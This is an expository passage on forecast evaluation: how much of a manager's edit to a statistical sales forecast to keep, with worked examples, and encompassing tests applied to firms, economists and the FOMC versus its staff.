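Petropoulos and colleagues studied monthly sales of 774 pharmaceutical products from one multinational company between October 2004 and October 2006. Managers there edited about 98% of the machine's forecasts. Of more than 18,000 edits, 49% improved the forecast and 25.4% more than doubled the machine's error. Overall, editing made forecasts 2.1% worse by Davydenko and Fildes's relative measure, which compares errors product by product.

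The researchers had expected managers to overreact after a big loss, for example by slashing the next forecast if the last one had been far too high. Managers did tend to make a very large edit the next month, but usually in the same direction that had just failed. About 33% of the edits that followed a big loss were big losses as well, compared with 23% of other edits. When a manager followed a big loss with a very large edit, the edited forecast was about 33% less accurate than the machine's.

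Petropoulos and colleagues considered several explanations, and the one left was that managers may have been acting on unreliable information and kept acting on it after it had failed. Managers might have deliberately forecast high because running out of a drug is worse than having too much of it, but they lowered forecasts more than 40% of the time. They might have been expecting an event that arrived late, but the machine's errors weren't unusually large afterward, as they should have been if the event had come.

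Some of the repetition may come from how a big loss is defined, though. An edit counts as a big loss when it is large relative to the machine's error, and the machine's errors stay small on products it forecasts well. Ordinary edits to such a product would then produce repeated big losses, even if the manager had no particular tendency to persist. The paper's figures are consistent with this. The machine's average error, scaled for each product, was 1.31 over all months but 1.11 in the months that followed two big losses in a row.

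### When direction is enough

For some uses, the size of a forecast matters little. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-seeking firms pay for professional forecasts whose errors are about as large as a naive model's. They found that the profits forecasts could earn were only very weakly related to the usual error statistics. *Professional economic forecasts* (1995) instead judged forecasters by whether they got the direction right, since earlier work had found directional accuracy to be highly correlated with profits from interest rates. By that standard, professional forecasts of US national output beat the cheap alternatives.

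The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits*, a case study for economics teachers, gives a deliberately extreme example. A price rises by 0.5 every period. One forecaster always predicts a fall of 0.5 and is off by 1 each time. Another always predicts a rise of 100.5 and is off by 100. Someone deciding whether to buy or sell a contract would do better to follow the second forecaster, who always gets the direction right.

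A trader who can only buy or sell a fixed quantity can ignore the predicted size, but a planner who orders stock can't. For item 1, ordering 125 units leaves the firm with 15 it can't sell, while ordering 100 leaves it 10 short.

Even the trader can lose money with a high hit rate, because the moves differ in size. Nine gains of 1 and one loss of 20 give a 90% hit rate but a net loss of 11. Henriksson and Merton's model sets this problem aside by assuming that an investor is as likely to be right about a large move as about a small one.

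People who judge forecasters informally tend to put too much weight on picking the right winner. Naborn (2024), working with Jonathan Bogard, asked 164 people to compare two imaginary pundits. One predicted that Smith would win an election by 9 points, and the other that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3. The first pundit missed the margin by 6 points and the second by 4, but people preferred the first. Small errors were a better sign of future skill in a simulation with real forecasts of American football games, where forecasters chosen for having picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next winner than forecasters chosen for small errors.

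Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, found a similar preference for exact hits. In one of the 16 studies, about 500 people watched two models make nine predictions each and then chose one to make a further prediction for money. One model was exactly right six times and missed by 3, 7 and 11 on the other three. The other missed every time, but never by more than 7. The payment fell with the square of the error, so the second model earned about 6 cents more on average, on a bonus of about a dollar, but 87% of people chose the first model.

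The preference has limits. Dietvorst offered a choice between two models. One was exactly right twice in ten tries and missed by 4 or 8 the rest of the time. The other was always off by 1, and 92% chose it.

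## How much of an edit to keep

All eight of the expert's edits in the right direction would have helped if they had been halved. A firm can therefore keep a fixed share of each edit instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. The share that works best also indicates whether the edits contained anything useful.

### The optimal weight

Call the share λ, so that the forecast becomes m + λa. A λ of 0 gives the machine forecast, 1 gives the edited forecast, and 0.5 gives the point halfway between them. The error that remains on each item is e − λa, and its mean square is:

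MSE(λ) = E[e²] − 2λE[ae] + λ²E[a²]

Here E[ ] stands for the average over all forecasts. Plotted against λ, this is a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is at the optimal weight:

λ* = E[ae] / E[a²]

The numerator is positive when edits tend to go in the same direction as the machine's errors, and the denominator is the average squared edit. The fraction is also the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin on a chart with edits on the horizontal axis and machine errors on the vertical axis.

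Keeping a share λ of every edit a lowers the mean squared error of the machine forecast by E[a²] × λ(2λ* − λ), where λ* is the best share to keep. Keeping the edits whole (λ = 1) changes this gain to E[a²](2λ* − 1), which is positive only if λ* is above one half. Keeping the best share gives a gain of λ*²E[a²], which is never negative.

| Optimal weight λ* | What the edits contain | Effect of keeping them whole |
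|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | They tend to point the wrong way, so reversing them would help | Worse than the machine |
| 0 | Nothing that a fixed share could use | Worse than the machine |
| Between 0 and ½ | Useful information, in edits that are too large or too noisy | Worse than the machine |
| Between ½ and 1 | Useful information | Better, but a smaller share would do better still |
| Above 1 | Useful information, in edits that are too timid | Better, but larger edits would do better still |

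### The weight for the ten items

In the ten-item example, a × e averages 123 and a² averages 290, so λ* is 123/290, or 0.424. The gain from keeping the edits whole is 290 × (2 × 0.424 − 1) = −44, the same loss as in the comparison of errors. Keeping 42.4% of each edit cuts the mean squared error from 67.6 to 15.4. For item 1, the expert's +25 shrinks to +10.6, and the forecast of 110.6 almost matches the outcome of 110. The expert's edits made the forecasts worse when kept whole, but they contained enough information to remove more than three-quarters of the machine's squared error.

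The figure of 15.4 is too optimistic because it comes from testing the weight on the same ten outcomes used to choose it. Leave-one-out estimation is a fairer check. It calculates the weight from nine items, applies it to the tenth, and repeats this for each item. The ten weights range from 0.39 to 0.45, and the mean squared error is about 17.7. Nearly two-thirds of that error comes from items 6 and 7, where the expert edited in the wrong direction, so any positive weight makes the forecast worse.

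Ten products is also a very small sample. The usual regression formula gives the weight a standard error of 0.077 and a 95% interval from about 0.25 to 0.60, and even this assumes that the ten products' errors are independent. Since the interval includes values on both sides of one half, we can't tell from these data whether keeping the expert's edits in full would help or hurt in the long run. The Diebold-Mariano test was also inconclusive. The next section tests whether the true weight could be zero.

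### Noise or overreaction

An optimal weight below 1 can mean that the expert consistently overreacts, or that the edits contain random noise. Suppose the best edit anyone could make with the expert's knowledge has an average square of 100, and the expert's edit is always twice the best edit. Then a × e averages 200 and a² averages 400, so λ* is 0.5. Halving the edits fully corrects the mistake and lowers the mean squared error by 100.

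Another expert's edits equal the best edit plus a random error whose square also averages 100. Then a × e averages 100 and a² averages 200, so λ* is again 0.5. But halving these edits halves the information along with the noise, so the gain is only 50.

The overreacting expert needs advice to make smaller edits. Averaging two independent edits would be better for the noisy expert. That halves the noise, raises the optimal weight to two-thirds and increases the gain to about 67. Averaging does not help the overreacting expert, who makes the same edit each time.

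To tell overreaction from noise, a firm could have the expert edit the same forecast twice, with enough time or other products in between that the expert forgets the first edit. Averaging the product of the two edits over many items removes the noise, because the noise in one edit is unrelated to the noise in the other. Dividing the result by the average of a × e gives the degree of overreaction, which is 400/200 = 2 for the expert who doubles everything and 100/100 = 1 for the noisy one. This only removes noise that changes between occasions, so a planner who believes the same false rumour both times would look like an overreactor.

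Where nobody has repeated judgments, a statistical model can do part of the job. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) splits forecasts into the three components in its title and explains them with coins. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster has to give the probability of two heads, which is 25% without further information. The researcher then reports two results, but the forecaster doesn't realise that one comes from an unrelated toss. The forecaster says 100% after a report of two heads and 0% otherwise. These forecasts average 25%, so they have no bias. Their variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is covariance with the outcome and counts as information. The remaining 0.125 is noise.

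If a machine had forecast 25% every time, the forecaster's departures from 25% would be edits, and the optimal weight on them would be information / (information + noise), or one third. Keeping a third of each edit gives 50% after a report of two heads and about 17% otherwise. These are the correct probabilities for someone who knows that one of the reported tosses is irrelevant. The Brier score is 0.1875 for the machine alone, 0.25 with the whole edits and 0.167 with a third of each edit.

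For real events, Satopää and colleagues apply the same split to an unobserved score, and an event happens if its score is above zero. They used data from a forecasting tournament that US intelligence sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In simulations, they gave untrained forecasters an information value of 0.20 and a noise value of 1.00, to resemble the real participants. With these values, the best weight on such a forecaster's reading is only one sixth. Training, teamwork and selecting the best forecasters all improved accuracy, mainly by reducing noise. The same team reported in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021) that simple averaging also works almost entirely by reducing noise.

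The model needs many events, and the tournament comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions. It counts as noise all variance in a forecaster's reading beyond its covariance with the outcome. This matters for edits because consistent overreaction would also show up as noise. Telling the two apart still takes repeated judgments, or several people with the same information.

### Constant errors

An editor who only corrects a constant bias in the machine's forecasts can still get a high weight. Suppose the forecasts are 5 units too low on average, and an editor adds 3 to half of them and 7 to the rest, at random. Edits and errors both average 5 and are otherwise unrelated, so a × e averages 25. The average of a² is 29, so λ* is 0.86. Keeping the edits whole lowers the mean squared error by 21, which could be mistaken for expertise, but adding 5 to every forecast would lower it by 25.

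Fitting e = c + λa solves this, because the intercept c accounts for any error that all the forecasts share. The weight λ is then the covariance of edits and errors divided by the variance of the edits. For the random 3s and 7s, c is 5 and λ is 0, so the editor knew nothing about individual items and the software can add the 5 itself. For the ten-item example, c is −0.2 and λ is 0.425, so the weight barely changes.

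Forecasters took some time to adopt the intercept. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, showed that a weighted average of two forecasts can have a lower mean squared error than either one, with weights calculated from past errors. Their weights add up to one, and their method assumes that neither forecast has a constant bias. For a machine forecast and its edited version, their formula gives the λ* above. Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, recommended regressing past outcomes on the forecasts, with an intercept and with weights that don't have to add up to one. This worked better than the usual weighted average on forecasts of quarterly hog prices.

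Letting the weights vary freely also corrects a machine whose forecasts are, say, always 10% too high. The ten-item example can't show this because every machine forecast in it is 100, so a percentage error would look the same as a constant one.

A machine's bias can also drift over time. In *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, Liu and Vasnev (2026) returned to the forecasts of monthly airline passenger miles in 1953 that Bates and Granger used. Two statistical methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their simple average had 150. Its errors tended to persist from month to month, with a correlation of about 54%. Liu and Vasnev added half of the previous month's error to each new forecast, which reduced the mean squared error to 103.

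In US surveys of professional economic forecasters, a correction of about half the last error was also a good starting point, but the benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead. An expert who edits based on last month's error may be making the same correction by hand. Before paying for such edits, a firm can have the software add the correction and check whether the edits still get a positive weight.

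### Half model, half manager

The best-known weight is one half. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) compared models with managers in five business forecasting situations. A combination always outperformed both the model and the manager alone. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two. Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a rule simple enough for any company to use, "50% model + 50% manager".

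Fildes and colleagues point out that the rule calls for independent forecasts from the model and the manager, whereas a planner who edits has already seen the machine's forecast. Averaging the machine and edited forecasts halves every edit. This helps when experts overshoot but makes forecasts worse when they are already too cautious.

Halving the edits leaves a wide margin for error in estimating λ*. By the formula for the gain, keeping half of each edit beats the machine alone whenever λ* is above a quarter, and beats keeping the whole edit whenever λ* is below three-quarters. For the ten items, halving gives a mean squared error of 17.1.

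In *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts*, Franses and Legerstee (2009) looked for the best weights on model and expert forecasts at a pharmaceutical firm. The firm's experts in 37 countries received forecasts from head office and then made their own. For each country and each of 12 forecast horizons, Franses and Legerstee tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A mixture was best in 89% of the 444 cases, the model alone in about 6% and the expert alone in about 5%. The average weight was close to one half, but the weights varied a lot between experts.

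The 89% overstates what a firm could achieve, because Franses and Legerstee chose each weight after seeing the outcomes, and a weight chosen that way can't do worse than the model or the expert alone. Still, if most of the experts had known nothing, the best weight should have fallen entirely on the model much more often. For forecasts up to five months ahead, age helped to predict the best weight, and experts aged around 40 got the most weight. That result comes from a regression on only 37 experts, so it is weak evidence for hiring decisions.

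### Separate weights for raises and cuts

Planners often misjudge increases and decreases differently, and a single weight does not capture this. Fildes and colleagues therefore estimated separate weights for raised and cut forecasts at the four British companies. They calculated the weights on roughly the first 80% of the records and tested them on the rest. The table shows average percentage errors in the test period, excluding the most extreme cases.

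| Edits | Machine alone | Whole edit | Half of each edit | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3 | 42.5 | 38.1 | 32.9 |
| Manufacturers, cut | 52.6 | 29.8 | 49.3 | 28.6 |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3 | 47.7 | 38.5 | 27.4 |
| Retailer, cut | 35.2 | 23.6 | 27.8 | 18.9 |

The estimated weights almost always did best, and the half rule did badly wherever the edits were already good. For the manufacturers' cuts, planners had weighted their information almost perfectly, so correcting the weights gained little. At the retailer, reweighting turned raises that had looked very harmful into forecasts more accurate than the machine's. Some of that gain may come from the method also rescaling the machine forecast, which was poor to begin with. The half rule did better on median error, beating the estimated weights for the manufacturers on both raises (18.1% against 18.9%)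 and cuts (16.9% against 18.4%).

Separate weights for cuts and increases are still too simple if large edits deserve less trust than small ones. Trapero, Fildes and Davydenko (2009), in *Non-Linear Identification of Judgmental Forecasts Effects at SKU-Level*, let the weight change with the size of the edit. They used data from a maker of household products and divided everything by the standard deviation of each product's sales so that high-volume products wouldn't dominate the results. With one weight per direction, the best share of an edit to keep was about 0.81 for cuts and 0.39 for increases.

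When they let the weight vary, the share to keep was a constant 0.82 for cuts. For increases, their formula gives 0.92 when the increase equals one standard deviation of sales, 0.69 at two, 0.38 at four and practically nothing at ten. So the low average weight on increases doesn't mean that planners were wrong to make modest ones. Squaring gives the largest edits most of the influence on λ*, so a few extreme increases can lower it for all the rest.

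Trapero and colleagues then tested the methods on the last months of each product's history, when experts raised 235 forecasts and cut 125. The errors below are average absolute errors, measured in standard deviations of sales.

| Edits | Machine alone | Whole edit | Half of each edit | One weight per direction | Weight depends on size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 0.929 | 0.725 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.698 |
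| Cut | 0.747 | 0.459 | 0.560 | 0.456 | 0.455 |

The size-dependent weight performed best, but only slightly. For edits that raised the forecast, one estimated weight did worse than halving every edit, and a little worse than keeping the edits in full. Trapero and colleagues warn that some of these small gaps might not recur in another sample.

Another way to get the same information is to predict the error of the edited forecast from the size of the edit, then add the predicted error to that forecast. A regression slope of −0.5 means that half of each edit is typically error, which corresponds to a λ* of 0.5. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero, 2010) found a slope very close to −0.5 for one company. A curve fitted better, and it implied that nearly all of a very large edit was error. In the test period, the edited forecasts were about 7% more accurate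 than the machine's, by a relative measure that compares errors product by product, and the edited forecasts with the correction were about 16% more accurate. The data appear to be the same 7,544 records from which Trapero and colleagues drew theirs, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

A firm can also feed the expert's forecast into the statistical model as an input. Baecke, De Baets and Vanderheyden (2017), in *Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement into statistical demand forecasting*, tested this with weekly forecasts at an international publisher. It improved accuracy in every scenario. Where the alternative of imposing the expert's prediction on the model as a restriction worked well, the input method captured less of the benefit, as would be expected of a method that partly discounts every expert. Overall, the input method still led to higher profits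 in their calculations.

All such corrections assume that people keep editing as before. Fildes and colleagues note that planners who know that software will rescale their edits may put in less effort or exaggerate the edits to compensate. A planner who wants +10 and expects the system to halve it can enter +20. A firm that uses these weights should therefore re-estimate them regularly.

### Why a simple average is hard to beat

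Keeping a fixed half of each edit can be more accurate than estimating the share to keep. Simple combinations of forecasts often beat sophisticated ones, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle, and much of the explanation is that estimated weights contain error. Using a share λ instead of λ* raises the mean squared error by E[a²](λ − λ*)². An estimated weight therefore adds, on average, E[a²] times its variance, while a fixed half adds E[a²](½ − λ*)². The estimate is better only if its variance is less than (½ − λ*)².

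If the true weight in the ten-item example is 0.424, the variance of the estimate is about 0.0059 and the squared distance of the true weight from one half is about 0.0058. These are nearly equal, so estimating the weight from ten records is no better than choosing one half without any data. The leave-one-out error was slightly higher with the estimated weight (17.7) than with halving every edit (17.1). With 40 similar records, the variance would fall to about 0.0015, and the estimated weight would be the better choice.

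Even with plenty of data, finding the best weights may improve a forecast only slightly. In the airline example, the best weights in hindsight, calculated from the monthly errors that Liu and Vasnev reprint, are 0.525 and 0.475. They lower the mean squared error from 150.0 to 149.9.

The problem grows with the number of forecasters. Optimal weights for ten experts depend on ten error variances and 45 covariances, and a few years of monthly records aren't enough to estimate 55 numbers precisely.

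Shrinkage reduces the damage by moving the estimated weight part of the way towards a simple value such as one half. The noisier the estimate, the further it should move. In the ten-item example, the variance of the estimate and the squared distance from one half are almost equal, so the best compromise is about halfway between 0.424 and 0.5, at 0.46. The expected squared error added by not knowing the true weight then falls from about 1.7 units to about 0.8. In practice, a firm doesn't know how far the true weight is from one half and has to judge this from its other experts or products.

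Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, lower the weight of any forecast far from the consensus and shrink all the weights towards values that reflect past accuracy. Their method outperformed the benchmarks on Walmart product sales and on forecasts from a US survey of economists, where members join and leave and few have long records. It did consistently well when past accuracy and current forecasts had a similar influence on the weights.

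With only a machine forecast and its edited version, there is no consensus, because both are equally far from their average. In the simplest version of the method, the weight on the edited forecast is a mixture of one half and the weight based on past accuracy, and it moves closer to one half as the forecasts get further apart. That would suit an expert whose large edits are as reliable as the small ones, but not the household products company, where the largest upward edits deserved almost no weight.

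## Testing whether one forecast already contains the other

In the ten-item example, the best share of each edit to keep was 0.42. But ten records could produce that figure by chance even if the true best share were zero, in which case the firm could ignore the edits. Forecasters say one forecast encompasses another when the best combination of the two gives the second no weight. An encompassing test checks whether the records are consistent with a zero weight.

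Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, trace the idea to Nelson's 1972 assessment of a large model of the US economy and to Granger and Newbold in 1973. In that early work, a forecast was "conditionally efficient" if combining it with a rival didn't significantly reduce its error variance. Chong and Hendry (1986) proposed encompassing tests as a check on economic models too large for conventional tests. The tests need only the two forecasts and the outcomes, not the equations behind them, so they also work when a person made one of the forecasts.

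### The test on the ten items

The usual version comes from Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*. They took the Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether the average of a series d is zero, and put a different d into it:

d = e₁(e₁ − e₂)

Here e₁ is the error of the forecast that might encompass its rival, and e₂ is the rival's error. The average of d is the numerator of the optimal weight on the rival, so the weight is zero exactly when the average is zero.

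The test of whether the machine forecast encompasses the edited one uses the machine error e as e₁ and the edited forecast's error, e − a, as e₂. The difference between them is the edit a, so d is a × e. The test of whether the edited forecast encompasses the machine's swaps the two errors, so d becomes a × (a − e).

| Item | Edit a | Machine error e | a × e | a × (a − e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +25 | +10 | 250 | 375 |
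| 2 | +15 | +8 | 120 | 105 |
| 3 | −20 | −6 | 120 | 280 |
| 4 | +10 | +4 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 | −20 | −12 | 240 | 160 |
| 6 | −10 | +2 | −20 | 120 |
| 7 | +10 | −4 | −40 | 140 |
| 8 | +25 | +14 | 350 | 275 |
| 9 | −10 | −8 | 80 | 20 |
| 10 | −15 | −6 | 90 | 135 |
| Average | | | 123 | 167 |
| Standard deviation | | | 117.6 | 104.2 |

For forecasts one period ahead, the statistic with the small-sample correction is the average divided by the standard deviation, times √(n − 1), which is 3 here. For a × e it is 3 × 123 / 117.6 = 3.14. If the machine forecast encompassed the edited one, a value at least this high would occur about 0.6% of the time, by a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. The test is one-sided because it assumes the weight on the rival forecast can't be negative. For a × (a − e) the statistic is 4.81, and the probability is about 0.05%.

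So neither forecast encompasses the other. The expert's edits made the forecasts less accurate, but there is strong evidence that they contained useful information.

These results are consistent with the inconclusive accuracy test. The encompassing tests check whether each average is zero, and both are well above zero. The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether the two averages are equal, using their difference, 123 − 167 = −44, as the average loss differential. The averages are too close together to distinguish with ten records.

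The evidence is also stronger than in the directional test, where someone choosing directions at random would have matched the expert's eight out of ten about 10% of the time. The encompassing test counts sizes as well as directions, and the expert's two wrong directions were on items 6 and 7, where the edit and the machine error were both small. Suppose someone made edits of the same sizes but tossed a coin for each direction. Six of the 1,024 possible sequences of tosses would give an average a × e of 123 or more. That is 0.6%, as with the t distribution, so that distribution isn't misleading here, although both calculations treat the ten products as independent.

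The edited forecast fails the test, with a result of 4.81, because its edits are too large, and moving each one back towards 100 lowers the error. The machine forecast was 100 for every product, so it can't have contained information about any one product that the expert lacked. In a firm whose machine forecasts vary from product to product, the same result could also mean that the expert threw away information in the machine forecast.

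### Why not an ordinary regression?

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold found that a simpler regression test, which divides the optimal weight by its standard error, is unreliable when forecast errors don't follow a normal distribution. Here it would give 0.424 / 0.077 = 5.5, compared with 3.14. If experts make their largest edits on the products that are hardest to forecast, a × e varies more than the regression formula allows, and the simpler test produces too many false positives. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold's version avoids this by measuring the variation in a × e directly.

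Even then, very extreme errors can make the test unreliable. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) studied data such as exchange rates, where rare, huge movements can make the variance of d infinite. In simulations, a Diebold-Mariano test that should have rejected 5% of the time rejected up to 70% of the time, however large the sample. The same mathematics applies to encompassing tests. The paper recommends subsampling, which sets the significance threshold by recalculating the statistic on many shorter stretches of the data.

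For forecasts made several periods ahead, the encompassing test needs an estimate of the same long-run variance as the accuracy test. Harvey and colleagues found in their 2017 simulations that this estimate was negative about as often as in the accuracy test.

### Four possible results

Because the analyst runs the test in both directions, there are four possible results.

| Machine encompasses edited forecast? | Edited forecast encompasses machine? | Likely weight on the edits | What the firm should do |
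|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Rejected | Between 0 and 1 | Combine the two forecasts |
| Rejected | Not rejected | Near 1 | Keep the edits whole |
| Not rejected | Rejected | Near 0 | Use the machine forecast |
| Not rejected | Not rejected | Unclear | Collect more records |

When the test rejects neither, the two forecasts may be almost identical, or there may be too few records to separate them. A small sample can also hide a modest contribution in the third row of the table, so a dozen records are too few for a firm to conclude from that result that its planners know nothing.

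The one-sided test also misses weights outside the range from 0 to 1. When the best weight on the edits is below 0, the test doesn't reject the hypothesis that the machine forecast encompasses the edited one. When it is above 1, the test doesn't reject the hypothesis that the edited forecast encompasses the machine's. A two-sided test would detect both cases.

A rejection shows only that the edits contain information missing from the machine's forecast. That information may still be in the machine's data. At Fildes and Goodwin's retailer, for example, a planner could have passed this test just by looking at recent sales.

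### Three regressions that can disagree

Forecasters also write the test as a regression of outcomes on forecasts, and Clements and Harvey compare three common forms. In each, f₁ is the forecast that might encompass the rival forecast f₂, and the analyst tests whether β₂ is zero.

| Label | Regression | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| FE(1) | y = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + ε | None |
| FE(2) | y = α + (1 − β₂)f₁ + β₂f₂ + ε | The weights add up to one |
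| FE(3) | y = α + f₁ + β₂f₂ + ε | The weight on f₁ is one |

Subtracting f₁ from both sides of FE(2) gives a regression of f₁'s error on the difference between the forecasts. For a machine forecast and its edited version, this is the equation e = c + λa from the last section. The same step turns FE(3) into a regression of f₁'s error on the rival forecast, the form Chong and Hendry used. Fair and Shiller argued in 1990 for FE(1), in which both weights are estimated from the data.

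If f₁ is efficient, meaning that its errors are uncorrelated with the forecast itself, then β₂ is zero in all three regressions or in none. Forecasts from a well-fitted model are efficient, but human forecasts often aren't, because a person who overreacts tends to be too high when the forecast is high and too low when it is low.

For example, suppose sales differ from their usual level by X + U plus random noise, where X and U are unrelated and have the same variance. The machine has data on X and forecasts X. The expert knows both but exaggerates, forecasting 2X + 2U. The best possible forecast is X + U, which is half the expert's, so the machine's forecast adds no information.

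FE(1) correctly gives the expert's forecast a weight of 0.5 and the machine's a weight of 0. FE(2) requires the weights to add up to one, so it can shrink the expert's forecast only by mixing in the machine's, which gets a weight of 0.6. An analyst could easily conclude from this that the machine's forecast contains information that the expert's lacks. FE(3) keeps the expert's forecast at full weight and gives the machine's a weight of −1 to cancel part of the exaggeration.

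Clements and Harvey found the same pattern in simulations of yes-or-no events. In two of their set-ups, f₁ used the right variable but reacted to it too strongly, and f₂ added no information. With 500 forecasts, a test that should have rejected 5% of the time did so 16% and 33% of the time with FE(2), less than 2% with FE(3), and about 5% with FE(1), so they recommend FE(1).

FE(2) is still useful to a firm that only wants to know whether to shrink its experts' edits. In the example above, mixing in the machine's forecast lowers the error, even though the machine contributes no information. FE(1) is better for finding out which forecast contains information the other lacks.

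An analyst can't run FE(1) on the ten items because every machine forecast is 100, so the regression can't separate the forecast's weight from the constant α. FE(2) and FE(3) give the same slope, 0.425, because the edited forecast is the edit plus 100.

The constant matters in FE(3). The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison*, a guide for economics teachers, gives Chong and Hendry's regression without it. On the ten items, that version has a slope of 0.014 and a t-statistic of 0.5, which suggests that the edits are worthless. The slope is small because the edited forecasts are all around 100 and the machine errors average almost zero, so a line through the origin has to be nearly flat.

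### Forecasts that are probabilities

The test works the same way for yes-or-no events scored with the Brier score. Suppose a machine gives each of many events a 60% chance and an expert raises them all to 70%. When an event happens, a × e is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. When it doesn't, a × e is 0.1 × (−0.6) = −0.06. If 60% of the events happen, a × e averages zero, and the machine encompasses the expert. If 70% happen, a × (a − e) averages zero instead, and the expert encompasses the machine. If 65% happen, both averages are positive, and the best forecast is halfway between the machine's and the expert's.

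The other common score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. A 99% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 4.6, while the worst possible Brier score is 1. For the encompassing test, the analyst finds the weights in FE(1) that give the combined forecast the best logarithmic score, then checks whether the weight on the rival forecast is significantly above zero.

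Clements and Harvey found that with unlimited data, tests based on the logarithmic and Brier scores give the same answer about whether one forecast encompasses another. In small samples, the logarithmic test too often indicates that the other forecast adds information. With 25 forecasts, it rejected a true hypothesis of encompassing 11% of the time instead of 5%, while the Brier test's rate was close to 5%.

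Real information is also harder to detect in small samples. In simulations where both forecasts mattered equally, the Brier version of FE(1) detected the rival forecast's contribution 25% of the time with 25 forecasts, 40% with 50 and 87% with 200.

*At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) uses a variant that regresses the outcome on the log-odds of each forecast, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of on the probabilities. This keeps the combined forecast between 0 and 1, which FE(1) doesn't guarantee.

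Clements and Harvey also applied their tests to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists for the probability that US output will fall. For the next quarter, the average of the economists' forecasts encompassed the forecasts of four of the five individuals tested, so those four added nothing detectable to the average. They then compared the average with a simple model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For the next quarter, neither encompassed the other, so a combination should have beaten both. For a year ahead, the model encompassed the average, but not vice versa.

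A similar method can compare an AI system with a prediction market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system built on language models, combines the system's forecasts with market prices using nonnegative weights that sum to one. On market questions from ForecastBench, the system had a Brier score of 0.075 and the market price 0.097. The system got a weight of 0.87, and adding the market price didn't improve accuracy on questions left out of the fitting. On a harder set of questions from heavily traded markets, the market was more accurate, scoring 0.111 against the system's 0.126. The system still got a weight of 0.33, and the combination scored 0.106, better than either alone.

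On the ForecastBench questions, the confidence interval for the market price's weight ran from 0 to 0.58, which is too wide to support the report's conclusion that the price added nothing. The evidence that the system added something to the more accurate market is firmer, since the interval for the system's weight was 0.12 to 0.47.

### When the machine's parameters are estimates

Forecasting software estimates its parameters from past data, and the estimates contain error. West (2000), in *Encompassing Tests When No Model Is Encompassing*, studied how this error affects a regression like FE(1) when both forecasts come from models and neither encompasses the other. For forecasts of new data, the ordinary standard errors are too small, and the shortfall grows with the number of forecasts relative to the number of observations used to fit the models. West recommends adding a term to the variance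 to account for the estimation error.

The form of the regression also affects how often the test wrongly rejects encompassing. Clements and Harvey simulated cases where one model did encompass the other, with twice as many forecasts as observations for fitting. A test that should have rejected 5% of the time did so about 14% of the time with FE(2), 8% with FE(3) and 5% with FE(1).

A firm needs such corrections if it wants to know whether its planners would improve on the software's model with perfect parameters. It doesn't need them to test whether the planners improve on the forecasts the software actually issued, because errors in the parameters are part of what the planners can fix.

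A different problem arises when one model is a special case of the other. Suppose a firm adds its expert's forecast to its model as an input, as Baecke and colleagues did at a publisher, and then tests the larger model against the original. If the expert's forecast is useless, its true coefficient is zero, and the two models' forecasts converge as the data grow. Both e₁ − e₂ and d then shrink towards zero, so the test statistic becomes a ratio of two numbers close to zero.

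Clark and McCracken (1999), in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, showed that the statistic doesn't follow a normal distribution when one model contains all the inputs of the other, and calculated the correct thresholds. When the larger model has one extra input and there are as many forecasts as observations in the first fit, the threshold for a one-sided 10% test is 0.955 instead of the usual 1.282. A firm that used the usual threshold would too often conclude that a useful expert adds nothing. They also proposed a new statistic that divides by the larger model's mean squared error instead of the variability of d, and it detected real contributions best in small samples.

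They used the tests to check whether unemployment helps to predict US inflation. The tests of equal accuracy gave no evidence that it does, but every encompassing test did.

### Do central bankers improve on their staff's forecasts?

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Its members see forecasts by the Federal Reserve's professional staff before publishing their own forecasts for the economy. In *The FOMC versus the Staff* (2008), Christina and David Romer asked whether the committee's forecasts add anything to the staff's.

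They used 68 forecasts each of inflation, unemployment and economic growth, made every February and July from 1979 to 2001, and ran the FE(1) regression:

outcome = a + b × staff forecast + c × FOMC forecast + error

For inflation and unemployment, b was large and statistically significant, and c was effectively zero. The two coefficients added up to 1.00 for inflation and 0.94 for unemployment, so the best forecast was close to the staff's own. For growth, the staff's forecasts didn't dominate in the same way.

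Romer and Romer also found that the differences between the two forecasts affected policy. When the committee expected more inflation than the staff did, it tended to set tighter policy than they would have expected from the staff forecast. They concluded that policymakers might be acting on information "of little or negative value". They suggested that the staff present policy options with forecast outcomes, and that the committee choose among them without debating the forecasts.

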